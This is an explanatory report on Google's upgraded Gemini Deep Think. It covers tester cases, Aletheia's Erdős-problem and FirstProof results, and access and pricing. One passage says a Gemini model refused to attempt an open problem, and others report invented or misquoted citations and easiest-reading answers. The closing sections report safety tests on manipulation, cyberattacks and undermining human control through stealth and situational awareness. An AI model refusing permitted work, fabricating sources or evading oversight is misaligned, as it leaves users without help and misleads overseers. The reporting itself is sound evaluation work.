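Google stresses that the field has very little training data. If so, Deep Think probably didn't find the flaw by remembering a published correction. But reviewing a paper may need less specialist data than proving something new in the field, because the paper contains many of the needed definitions and a reader can check the later steps against them.

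Carbone already knew the technology and its problems. The abstract of her 2025 paper, *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI*, opens with the main drawback of using these models for advanced mathematics.

A better-documented case makes Google's claim easier to believe. When Google researchers used Gemini as an adversarial reviewer, it found a bug in a cryptography paper by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev. Mohnblatt (2026) explained in *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* how the model caught a bug that people had missed. Other specialists can check the bug in Guan and Yogev's paper for themselves, which they can't do for the paper Carbone checked.

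Even if Deep Think was right about Carbone's paper, other mathematicians can't judge from one success how far to trust its next objection. Suppose 10 of 100 papers contain a serious flaw, and a model flags 8 of them but also flags 18 of the 90 sound papers. Only 8 of its 26 warnings, or about 31%, would be right. Such a model could still be useful, because an expert can often check one specific objection much faster than a whole paper, but its warnings alone would be a poor basis for rejecting papers.

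Google tried this kind of review on a larger scale for the STOC 2026 conference, with a tool that checks papers before their authors submit them (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*). With many papers, researchers can count both real errors and false alarms.

### A recipe for growing thin films

The second tester was Haozhe "Harry" Wang's laboratory at Duke University. The university's *Duke's Semiconductor Game Changers* (2026) describes Wang's work as manufacturing semiconductors at the atomic scale to move electronics beyond silicon. According to his Duke profile, the lab specialises in atomic layers.

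Google says Deep Think designed a recipe for growing thin films larger than 100 μm, a target that earlier methods had struggled to reach. One hundred micrometres is a tenth of a millimetre, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. The figure almost certainly refers to the film's width, since a film that thick would not usually be called thin.

Google doesn't name the material or the growth method. Chemical vapour deposition is a common way to grow atomically thin semiconductors. A furnace turns the ingredients into vapour, and a stream of gas carries them over a flat surface, where they react and leave atoms behind. Small crystals start at scattered points and spread sideways until they meet. The recipe sets the temperatures, gas flow, pressure and timing.

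These settings affect how large the crystals grow. Scientists at Rice University recorded the growth of molybdenum disulfide, a widely studied 2D semiconductor. Of the conditions they tested, a high temperature with a low gas flow gave the largest crystals on average. Growing large crystals generally requires starting only a few and then supplying each with enough material to keep spreading. Some growers therefore use one set of conditions to start the crystals and another to join them into a film.

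Crystal size matters because the atoms of neighbouring crystals usually don't line up, and the boundary between them obstructs electric current, so manufacturers would like each device to sit within a single crystal. A square crystal 100 μm wide has room for 100 test devices if each takes up a square 10 μm wide. That is enough for many laboratory experiments, but chip factories process whole wafers.

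China's national science foundation, NSFC (2026), lists three of the main obstacles to industrial use of 2D semiconductors as the difficulty of making large single crystals, slow growth and impurities. According to Southeast University (2026), Chinese researchers addressed all three in a paper published in *Science* on 30 January, less than two weeks before Google's announcement. They grew single crystals 150 mm across by first letting oxygen react with the ingredients, which sped up growth and reduced carbon contamination.

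Those crystals are 1,500 times as wide as the films Google described, so 100 μm is not a record for 2D semiconductors in general. It could still be a real advance if Wang's material is much harder to grow than molybdenum disulfide. We can't tell, because Google hasn't said how large a film the lab's earlier recipes produced.

Testing a recipe means growing the film and measuring it, which Wang's lab was well equipped to do. *Welcome Your New Lab Mate* (Tie, 2025) describes an automated microscope that the lab built using ChatGPT and an image model from Meta. The microscope examines 2D materials as accurately as a trained graduate student and much faster. The lab's experience with AI may also have helped it get more out of Deep Think than a typical lab would.

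Google's wording implies that the lab grew a film of the required size, but Google gives no measurements, cites no paper and doesn't say how many recipes the lab tried. The number of recipes matters because researchers usually spend months adjusting the temperature, composition and timing of a deposition process, according to UChicago PME's *Self-driving lab learns to grow materials on its own*. The Chicago system automates this work for thin metal films, using robots to run the experiments and AI to choose the next settings.

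Deep Think might have produced a good recipe on the first attempt, based on its knowledge of crystal growth. Or the lab might have tried several suggestions and given it the results, in which case the recipe would owe much to trial and error. To distinguish between these possibilities, the lab could give its own researchers, plain Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think the same number of furnace runs, then compare the films.

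### From a sketch to a printed part

The third tester, Anupam Pathak, leads research and development in Google's Platforms and Devices division. Pathak used to run Liftware, which made stabilising spoons for people with hand tremors. Google says Pathak tested the upgrade to speed up the design of physical components, but doesn't say what the components were, how much time the upgrade saved or whether anyone built them. This is the weakest of the three cases because Google reports a test but no result.

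Google separately described how Deep Think can turn a sketch into a file for a 3D printer by analysing the drawing and modelling the shape. Google doesn't explain these steps, but language models usually design solid objects by writing code. SOTA Letters' *Prompt-to-Print* names OpenSCAD and KCL as languages for this and argues that they suit AI far better than drawing-based design software.

In OpenSCAD, for example, a simple wall bracket could be a block 60 mm long with two cylinders subtracted from it to make screw holes. Running the program produces a 3D model, which the user can export as a surface made of small triangles. A second program, called a slicer, cuts the model into layers and works out the path of the printer's nozzle. If the user wants a thicker bracket, the language model can change just one number in the code.

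The first difficulty is reading the sketch. A single drawing doesn't show the back of an object, and a rough one often leaves out dimensions, so the model has to infer the missing details. The upgrade scored only half a point higher than Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, so its extra reasoning may not help much with this step.

Code can also run without errors but describe a part that doesn't work. A peg exactly 5 mm wide won't slide into a hole of the same width, because printers aren't perfectly accurate and the parts need some clearance. A large overhang may sag during printing unless something supports it.

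Strength is harder to judge, since a weak part can look like a strong one. MIT's *Generative AI tool helps 3D print personal items that sustain daily use* describes a system called MechStyle. Its generative model reshapes an object, such as a wall hook, to suit the user's taste, while a simulation checks how each change affects the structure and protects vulnerable areas. Google mentions no such check in its sketch demonstration. Deep Think might be able to write a simulation if asked, but someone would still have to confirm that the simulated loads and material properties were realistic.

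Markus Buehler, an engineering professor at MIT, has described using Deep Think to design and print a bridge inspired by a spider's web. He valued being able to adjust the design through conversation. His favourable account comes from outside Google and supports the claim that Deep Think can produce a usable file for a complicated shape, but a printed model doesn't show how much weight the design could carry. *Prompt-to-Print* also makes an enthusiastic case for AI-written designs, but states that the tools need much more work before they can match a full product-design process.

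### What the testimonials leave out

Readers can infer almost nothing about Deep Think's success rate from these cases, because Google chose them and hasn't said how many people tested the upgrade or how often it failed them. If 60 testers had each tried one hard problem, Deep Think would have solved about three at a success rate of 5% and about 30 at a rate of 50%, and Google could have published the same three successes either way.

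The examples also don't compare Deep Think with anything else. Carbone might have found the flaw, and Wang's lab might have got an equally good recipe, with plain Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. This matters to anyone paying for the mode, which cost about 14 times as much per puzzle as Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2.

The testers were not all independent, since Pathak works for Google. Carbone and Wang don't, and both have academic reputations to protect, so their cases are more credible. But Google says it updated Deep Think in close partnership with scientists. If the testers were among those partners, the company may have tuned the mode on problems like theirs.

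The most systematic outside assessment, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, covers only mathematics and an earlier version of Deep Think, which Google released to the public in 2025. Google commissioned the assessment. Epoch AI found that Deep Think had become better at using background knowledge and making precise calculations, and that it could be a helpful research assistant, but that it showed limited creativity and sometimes had trouble with citations.

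The trouble with citations is consistent with an assessment of Google's research version, in which mathematicians found invented facts and references. Such errors are a serious weakness in a reviewer, because an objection to a proof may depend on what an earlier paper established.

Epoch AI's findings make Carbone's case the most believable of the three. Checking a proof requires knowledge and precision more than originality, and an expert can confirm the result by reading the disputed step. Designing a new growth recipe or mechanical part may take more creativity, and testing one requires a furnace or a printer. The upgrade runs on a much stronger model than the one Epoch AI tested, so it may have improved on both weaknesses, but Google's three accounts give too little detail to show whether it did.

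## Mathematics and computer science research done with Deep Think

Google's researchers have published much fuller accounts of Deep Think's work in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with prompts, complete proofs and, in one study, a count of the failures. Most of this work used internal systems built on Deep Think, not the mode available to subscribers.

### How Aletheia works

Aletheia is Google DeepMind's mathematics agent built on Deep Think. Feng and colleagues describe three parts, each of which makes several calls to a Gemini model. A generator writes a candidate proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier checks it for errors, and a reviser tries to repair them. Aletheia repeats this process until the verifier approves a proof. If it reaches a preset limit on attempts first, it returns no solution.

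Aletheia's answers are more reliable because it gives up on some problems. It answered 29 of the 30 olympiad-style problems in IMO-ProofBench and scored 96% on those. On FutureMath Basic, Google's set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% but got more than 82% of those right. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers if fewer were wrong, because they have little time to check them.

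Aletheia can also search the web. This matters more in research than in olympiad problems, since a proof may rely on theorems from decades of papers. Google had to train the model extensively to use search, not just give it internet access, before it largely stopped inventing papers. Letting it run Python programs reduced calculation errors only slightly, probably because Gemini already made few of them.

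### The 700 Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report running Aletheia on all 700 problems the site listed as open in early December 2025. Mathematicians then graded every answer that Aletheia's verifier had accepted.

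| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 700 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No answer passed the verifier | 488 | 69.7 |
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 19.6 |
| Too ambiguous to mark | 12 | 1.7 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 7.1 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 | 1.3 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 0.6 |

Google DeepMind (2026) announced "autonomous solutions to four open questions" the day before it released the February upgrade. The claim is accurate, but two of the four solve only part of a problem. Answers that passed Aletheia's own check were still about twice as likely to be wrong as right, and the mathematicians had to review 53 answers for each new result.

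Most of the 50 correct answers to unintended questions came from terms that were ambiguous without the definitions on Bloom's site, which Aletheia didn't have. In a few cases the site, or Erdős, had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. The model also tends to pick the reading that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that it wasn't the intended one.

The best of the four new results is the solution to problem 1051. It concerns a sequence of whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on that grows so fast that the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. Erdős asked whether the sum

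1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + 1/(*a*₃*a*₄) + …

must be irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. Aletheia proved that it must.

The proof assumes that the sum is a fraction with denominator *q*. Multiplying the part of the sum from the *n*th term onwards by *q* and by the first *n* numbers in the sequence cancels every denominator and leaves a positive whole number, which must be at least 1. This sets a lower limit on the rest of the sum, which also forces the sequence to grow regularly, with *a*ₙ close to *L* raised to the power 2ⁿ for some *L* above 1. The product of the first *n* numbers is then roughly *L* to the power 2 × 2ⁿ, but the rest of the sum is only about 1 divided by *L* to the power 3 × 2ⁿ. That is far below the limit, so the sum can't be a fraction.

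The experts on the project thought that none of the four results merited a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. Problem 652, for instance, follows immediately from a published theorem. For problem 654, which concerns distances between points in the plane, Aletheia found an elementary counterexample to the version on the site. Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia answered that version incorrectly.

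### What the checking loop adds

Feng and colleagues also gave plain Deep Think the 13 problems that Aletheia had answered as intended. Deep Think solved eight, using the same underlying model and about twice the computation.

Most of the difference between Aletheia and Deep Think came from five problems for which Aletheia had found a published solution. Deep Think, working without the agent, solved only one of these, but it solved seven of the other eight, for which Aletheia had worked out an argument itself.

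The comparison covers only problems that Aletheia had solved, which favours Aletheia because Deep Think might have solved others. But the comparison also leaves out any reduction in wrong answers on problems that neither system can solve, which may be the verifier's main benefit.

### A test with unpublished solutions

The Erdős study used a model from November 2025 that Feng and colleagues call substantially weaker than its January successor. The FirstProof contest better shows what the newer models could do. Academic mathematicians with no connection to AI companies chose ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. They released the problems on 5 February 2026 and the solutions eight days later.

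Google ran Aletheia twice, once with the model behind the February upgrade and once with the January model. Aletheia answered the same six problems both times and produced no solution to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged the better of the two answers correct for all six problems, although two of the seven who read the solution to Problem 8 disagreed.

That count assumes someone can tell which answer is better. One run got four of its six answers right and the other got five, so a quarter of the twelve were wrong. That error rate is still much lower than in the Erdős study. The stronger models probably explain part of the improvement, but the FirstProof problems also had known solutions and careful wording, which many Erdős problems lack.

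Deep Think without the agent solved one of the ten problems, as far as Feng and colleagues know, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved two. An internal OpenAI model solved five with some human guidance. Aletheia's solution to Problem 7 took about ten times as much computation as anything Google had seen it use before.

### Papers written with Aletheia

Aletheia also contributed to several research papers. The table gives the division of labour in four of them.

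| Subject | What people did | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry | Posed the question for three families of groups and wrote the paper | Aletheia found all the mathematics, using methods from another field |
| Arrangements of particles in which no two are neighbours | Posed the questions and worked out the detailed proofs for the harder one | Deep Think proved an initial inequality; Aletheia outlined a strategy for the harder case |
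| A more general form of Erdős problem 1051 | Proved a first extension, then weakened the conditions and completed a rigorous proof | Aletheia solved the original; Deep Think suggested a wider version without a full proof |
| The speed of an algorithm for decisions under uncertainty | Proved that the algorithm was fast enough | Aletheia improved one of the bounds in the proof |

Feng and colleagues rate their results on a scale from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough. They consider the eigenweights paper publishable and essentially autonomous, and put none of their results in the top two categories. Tony Feng leads the Aletheia project with others, wrote that paper and helped pose its problem, so an outside rating would be more credible. The project does acknowledge that the eigenweights, particle and algorithm papers came from a wider test on research problems, and that the models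 made no progress on most of those problems without help.

### Case studies in computer science

Woodruff and colleagues present 17 case studies, mostly from theoretical computer science, in which researchers usually worked by conversing with an internal version of Deep Think. Like Google's testimonials, these are selected successes and don't show how often the model failed.

The model needed the least help with a conjecture about assigning items to people as the items arrive in random order. Researchers gave it the paper containing the conjecture and asked it to find and solve an open question. The conjecture concerns a simple method that gives each item to whoever gains most from it at that moment. Under the conjecture, adding a copy of an item to the end of the order would on average add no more value than the item itself would if moved there.

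The model picked the conjecture and built a counterexample with three items and two people. Across the six possible orders, the copies add 122.6 units of value, while the moved items add 121.8. The researchers checked the arithmetic. The counterexample rules out one way to prove a better guarantee for the method, but the best possible guarantee is still unknown.

Euiwoong Lee did much more of the work in a study of Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A well-known algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. It represents the points as arrows in space, and researchers already knew how to improve the guarantee when the arrows needed only two or three dimensions. Lee realised that a certain geometric fact would extend the improvement to any fixed number of dimensions, and asked the model to prove that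 fact.

The model's proof used measure theory that Lee couldn't fully check. Lee asked for the source of every difficult step, looked up the theorems and gave them back to the model until the proof was clear to someone outside the field. The proof shows that an improvement exists but not how large it is.

In the cryptography paper where the model found a bug, Guan and Yogev claimed a new way to make very short proofs that a long computation is correct. One definition required two digests of the data to match for every random choice, but the construction made them match only with high probability. An attacker could look for the rare exceptions and forge a proof of something false. The researchers using the model had prompted it to write a review, criticise and revise its findings, then repeat the process. Two outside cryptographers confirmed the flaw but noted that the model had also raised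 less relevant objections.

Woodruff and colleagues draw some general advice from these projects:

- Break a hard problem into smaller claims, and point to the exact step that is wrong when a proof fails.
- Have the model list the outside theorems it needs, then find their precise statements in a reliable source.
- For long calculations, let the model write programs that test its formulas numerically, and feed any error messages back to it automatically.
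- Give the model relevant papers, but take them away if it recognises an open problem and refuses to try.

### A proof about Steiner trees

Karthik C. S., a computer scientist at Rutgers, ran into that last difficulty with a conjecture about Steiner trees. A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, and it may include extra junctions. In a triangle with sides of length 1, for example, two sides connect all three corners with a total length of 2. Connecting each corner to a junction in the middle instead reduces the total to √3, or about 1.73.

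The conjecture represents each edge of a graph as a point. Each vertex has its own axis, and the edge between two vertices becomes the point with coordinate 1 on their two axes and 0 on all the others. Two points are √2 apart if their edges share a vertex and 2 apart if they don't. In a star graph, all the edges meet at one vertex, so every pair of points is √2 apart. The conjecture states that, among graphs with the same number of edges, the star has the shortest Steiner tree.

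The star's points are as close together as the rules allow, but the extra junctions could in principle help another graph more.

The proof pairs each point from an arbitrary graph with a point from the star. Moving every point to its partner never increases the distance between two points. By the Kirszbraun extension theorem, any such map extends to the whole space without increasing any distance, so the extended map also determines where each junction goes. Applying it to the other graph's shortest tree gives a network that connects all the star's points and is no longer than that tree. The star's shortest tree can't be longer than this network, which proves the conjecture.

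David Woodruff wrote the first prompt and gave the internal model the paper containing the conjecture. The model suggested two approaches. Karthik and colleagues had already tried one. The other used Kirszbraun's theorem, and the model dropped it because the theorem's proof is not elementary, although nobody had asked for an elementary proof.

Karthik then turned to an ordinary Gemini model without Deep Think, which refused to attempt an open problem. Without the paper, it produced a loose argument and filled in the gaps Karthik pointed out. After Karthik showed it the internal model's abandoned idea, it wrote the full proof. The internal Deep Think model had found the key theorem, but a person saw that the idea was worth pursuing.

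The result is a first step towards showing that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the shortest tree in high dimensions. Whether one can was still an open question when Woodruff and colleagues wrote their paper.

### The AI co-mathematician

Karthik had to carry ideas from one chat to another by hand. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2026 to organise this kind of work. The system uses commercially available Gemini models, including Deep Think, without special training.

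The user talks to a coordinating agent, which helps turn a vague aim into a question and a list of goals. Once the user approves them, the coordinator assigns each goal to other agents, which work in parallel and share files. The user can read their progress reports and redirect them at any time. Reviewing agents check the work, and any step they can't settle is marked in the draft's margin for the user to look at. The system keeps a record of failed approaches so that neither the user nor the agents unknowingly repeat them.

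Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners in a corridor. A mathematician uploads a paper and asks for an upper limit on the area. One group of agents searches for earlier methods. Another designs a computer search, has Deep Think prove that the search would give a valid limit, and writes the software. A third runs the software on many machines. Zheng and colleagues don't present the example as a solution to the problem.

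The system scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems with short answers, a record at the time. Zheng and colleagues also report that early users solved open problems and found references they had overlooked. The benchmark score doesn't measure how much the system helps a mathematician, because FrontierMath problems have a clear question and a single answer, and much of the system's design is meant for research that has neither.

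### Invented and misquoted sources

In Epoch AI's 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 10% on the same FrontierMath tier, also a record at the time. But when the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tried it on eight problems from his own research, its answers to six of them cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. He concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand. GPT-5 Pro did much better on the same problems. Another mathematician, Dan Romik, found Deep Think's references accurate in two number theory tasks, so the failure rate may vary a lot with the subject.

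Later systems still make these mistakes, although the type has changed. Without web search, Google's model supported a claim about knots with a paper that didn't exist. After training with search, it cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that isn't in it. Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 652 cited a theorem that the mathematicians couldn't find and used the wrong numbers from a related one, though the argument worked once they corrected it. For problem 1105, Aletheia made up publication details for an unpublished paper.

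A misquoted paper is harder to catch than an invented one, because checking that the paper exists won't reveal the error. In March 2026, Feng and colleagues still called hallucination a common failure. They give examples but no rate, so it isn't clear how much the February upgrade improved on the version Ivanisvili tested.

### Credit and checking

A correct proof may not be new. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine apparently new solutions to Erdős problems, but only four remained after they searched the literature and consulted other experts. This checking took longer than any other part of the project.

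Some of the earlier solutions were very obscure. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is nearly the same as a 2012 exercise used to select China's olympiad team. Before Erdős posed problem 333, he had co-written a paper that settles it. Many of the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were hard.

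In four cases, Aletheia worked out a solution that already existed, and its logs don't show it opening the source. It might still have learned the idea in training, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They think this very likely for problem 1089, because the model's reasoning repeatedly mentions a sequel to the 1981 paper. It seems unlikely for problem 935, because the comment on Bloom's site with the same construction appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the logs show that Aletheia never visited the page.

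In a similar case from the computer science studies, Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi used the model to improve a 1998 bound on the number of ways to pair up the points of certain networks. After the paper appeared online, Leonid Gurvits pointed out that he had already improved that bound. Kawarabayashi and the model had both missed his result, which takes a slightly different form from the model's.

Finding an old solution is useful, but announcing it as a discovery is harmful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that Bloom's site had not marked as solved. Mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that others had already solved.

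Feng and colleagues argue that only people should be authors of mathematics papers, because only people can take responsibility for errors and missing credit. For work that depends on AI, they recommend publishing the important prompts and outputs along with a short record of who contributed what. Publishing these lets readers judge the credit for themselves, but it can't show what a model learned in training.

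Wrong proofs can also be hard to recognise. In Epoch AI's study, Deep Think gave the right answer to one olympiad problem in four of ten attempts, each time with completely wrong reasoning. Experts may also disagree about whether a proof is acceptable. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051, in which one step relied on "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted this and one thought it too vague. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published the proof from another run.

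Formal verification would settle that kind of dispute. A mathematician or an AI system rewrites the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. Kevin Barreto did this for the solution to problem 1051. If Aletheia had needed a formal proof for every answer, the 137 fundamentally wrong answers could not have passed unless the formal version misstated the problem.

But formal verification would not have caught the 50 answers to unintended questions or the nine solutions that were already known. It also restricts which results a system can use, because mathematicians have translated only a small part of the literature into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in formal language, helps detect misstated problems by including easier versions with known answers. If a system disproves an easier version known to be true, one of the definitions is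 probably wrong. This catches some translation mistakes, but an expert still has to decide whether the formal statement is what Erdős meant.

### Larger results later in 2026

In March 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous AI result that came close to the standard of the top five mathematics journals. Deep Think later solved other problems, and *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted mathematics, credits it with disproving a 1981 conjecture in logic. By then, other companies' systems had settled much more famous questions.

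On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. The problem was also on Bloom's site, but unlike the ones Aletheia solved, it had attracted serious attention for decades.

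Two months later, on 20 July, Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). The counterexample came from work with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The conjecture held that if a map defined by polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can always undo it. Checking a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output.

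## Access, price and safety documentation

Google AI Ultra subscribers could use the upgraded Deep Think in the Gemini app from 12 February. Zenken's *Gemini Usage Limits Explained* (2026) lists the plan's March price as $249.99 a month, with half off for the first three months. Google's cheaper plans didn't include Deep Think.

Ultra subscribers got up to 10 Deep Think prompts a day, according to a help page Google had online in April. Zenken gives the same limit for March, so it probably applied in February too. The plan allowed 500 prompts a day to Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think. Deep Think's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was 192,000 tokens (about 144,000 words), compared with a million tokens for the ordinary models.

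A subscriber who used all ten daily prompts for a month would have paid about 83 cents per prompt. ARC Prize put the computing cost of one puzzle at $13.62, so the subscription was a bargain for anyone who sent Deep Think hard problems every day.

Developers had to apply for API access, which The Decoder reports Google offered through an early access programme on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building with AI models. Google invited scientists, engineers and companies to express interest, but its announcement gave no price.

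These limits also made Google's results hard to check. At ten prompts a day, one subscriber would need 250 days to ask Deep Think the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Anyone who wanted to repeat that test in a reasonable time needed Google's permission to use the API.

### What has changed since

Google dropped the daily prompt limits in May 2026. Li's *Gemini app now has compute-based usage limits* explains that the app now limits subscribers by how much computation they use, with an allowance that refreshes every five hours until they reach a weekly cap. Google warns that Deep Think prompts use up the allowance faster than ordinary ones. Google also cut the price of the $250 Ultra plan to $200 and added a $100 version with a quarter of the allowance.

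For a time, the $100 plan may not have included Deep Think, because Google listed it only for "eligible" Ultra plans. In October, Google extended it to AI Pro, the next plan down, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access*.

Google has made Deep Think more widely available, but it is no longer the only way to get Google's best reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (Google, 2026) announced Argon for Pro and Ultra subscribers on 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's most capable model, reached Ultra subscribers and paying developers on 10 November. According to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026), developers paid $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices were due to double on 1 December. It isn't clear whether Deep Think now runs on a Gemini 4 model, or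 whether developers still have to apply for it.

### When the safety results appeared

A model card is a developer's short description of a model's intended uses, limitations and safety test results. Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to testing its most advanced models for abilities that could cause severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation or automated AI research. It also includes exploratory tests of whether a model could undermine human control.

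The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Each level has a lower alert threshold, and a model that reaches it may reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

Neither Google's 12 February announcement of the upgrade nor Google DeepMind's evaluation document mentions a safety test. Google published safety results a week later in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which reports a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". For details of the tests, the card refers readers to a November 2025 report on the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google doesn't appear to have published a separate model card or framework report for the upgrade.

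Google documented earlier versions differently. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had its own model card, dated 1 August 2025, the day of the model's release. For the first Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says only that the safety and framework results with the mode on were "consistent with" those for the plain model, and gives no separate figures.

### The criticism and Google's reply

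Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the upgrade's system card, or model card. He wrote that it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one", given the jump in capabilities. He argued that companies have a bad incentive if they face scrutiny for disclosing risks but can avoid it by publishing nothing.

According to thezvi, Google first replied with a statement it had to correct. It then argued that the upgrade's greater capability didn't trigger the framework's requirements, but said it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. thezvi called both the argument and the delay unacceptable.

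Google's position is hard to assess under the framework's rule for new versions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a later version of a model needs a further risk assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google decides this from its own tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. In its announcement, it called the ARC-AGI-2 score "unprecedented" and the Codeforces rating "staggering", which sounds like a material increase. But the rule sets no figure, and a model can get much better at puzzles without becoming much more capable of causing harm.

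For a week, Ultra subscribers were using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet announced and for which it had published no safety results, with or without Deep Think. Google's position would be easier to defend if the upgrade had only added computation to a model with published safety results.

The model card was much better than nothing, thezvi wrote, but too brief for a model that could count as one of the most advanced. thezvi also wrote that the model had reached several alert thresholds, but the card reports only one, for cyberattacks.

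Google had faced a similar complaint the year before. On 2 April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a model card was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published one a week later.

### Why a mode can need its own tests

A safety test measures what a model can do with a certain amount of computation. With more, the same model may succeed at something it previously failed. Suppose a dangerous task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would complete the whole task about 11% of the time. Deep Think made about a third fewer errors than the plain model on ARC-AGI-2. The same reduction in errors at each step would raise the success rate to about 24%.

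Google's framework report lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as the first to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but only Deep Think for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google initially couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level itself, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't.

Noam Brown of OpenAI thought the critics had missed a larger problem. Most companies wrote their safety frameworks around 2023, before using more computation per answer made much difference. Brown proposed measuring what a model can do with a set budget, such as $1,000 of computation and very good supporting software. He thought the release made little difference to safety, but this assumed that such tests were the norm.

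thezvi agreed that companies should test this way but didn't think it excused Google. If outsiders could already build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such software from the start. If they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. Working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question is also difficult and expensive, and a ready-made mode saves a malicious user that work.

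### What the tests found

The table compares the February results with those for Gemini 3 Pro. Neither model reached a critical level in any area.

| Area | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, February 2026 | Alert threshold in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Accurate and occasionally actionable information | Highly accurate and actionable information, but incomplete at critical stages | Not reached |
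| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and none of 13 full attacks | No more capable than without Deep Think | Reached by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Manipulation (highest odds ratio) | 3.6 | 3.6 | Not reached |
| AI research (average score; human solution = 1) | 1.04 | 1.27 | Not reached |
| Undermining human control | Solved 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests | Stronger situational awareness, similar stealth | Not reached |

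In the first area, Google's experts judge whether the model would help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm by comparing its answers with what an attacker could find on the web. The description of the results changed from "occasionally actionable" to "highly accurate and actionable", so the remaining safety margin depends on what the model leaves out at critical stages.

Google also changed how it measures this risk, and says the updated framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. The change probably explains why Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had, even though the newer model did better on one set of biology questions and about as well on a set of virology questions. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

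The cyberattack result is the most surprising, because Deep Think had done so well at programming. Google found that the mode performed "considerably worse" once it accounted for the cost of computation, and showed no sign of greater capability even with a lot of computation. Counting the cost makes sense because Google is concerned with how much cheaper a model makes an attack.

The scoring may also explain why Deep Think added so little. In the November tests, Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked, as pass@8 does. If Google scored the February tests the same way, the model without Deep Think already had most of the benefit of exploring many approaches. Counting any success is a realistic way to test for attacks, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and doesn't need Deep Think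 to pick out the right one.

To test for manipulation, Google measures how often people change their beliefs after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. It compares this with the rate among people who read flashcards with arguments on the topic. An odds ratio of 3.6 means that if 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, about 47% of those who talked to the model would. Deep Think's extra reasoning didn't raise the highest ratio.

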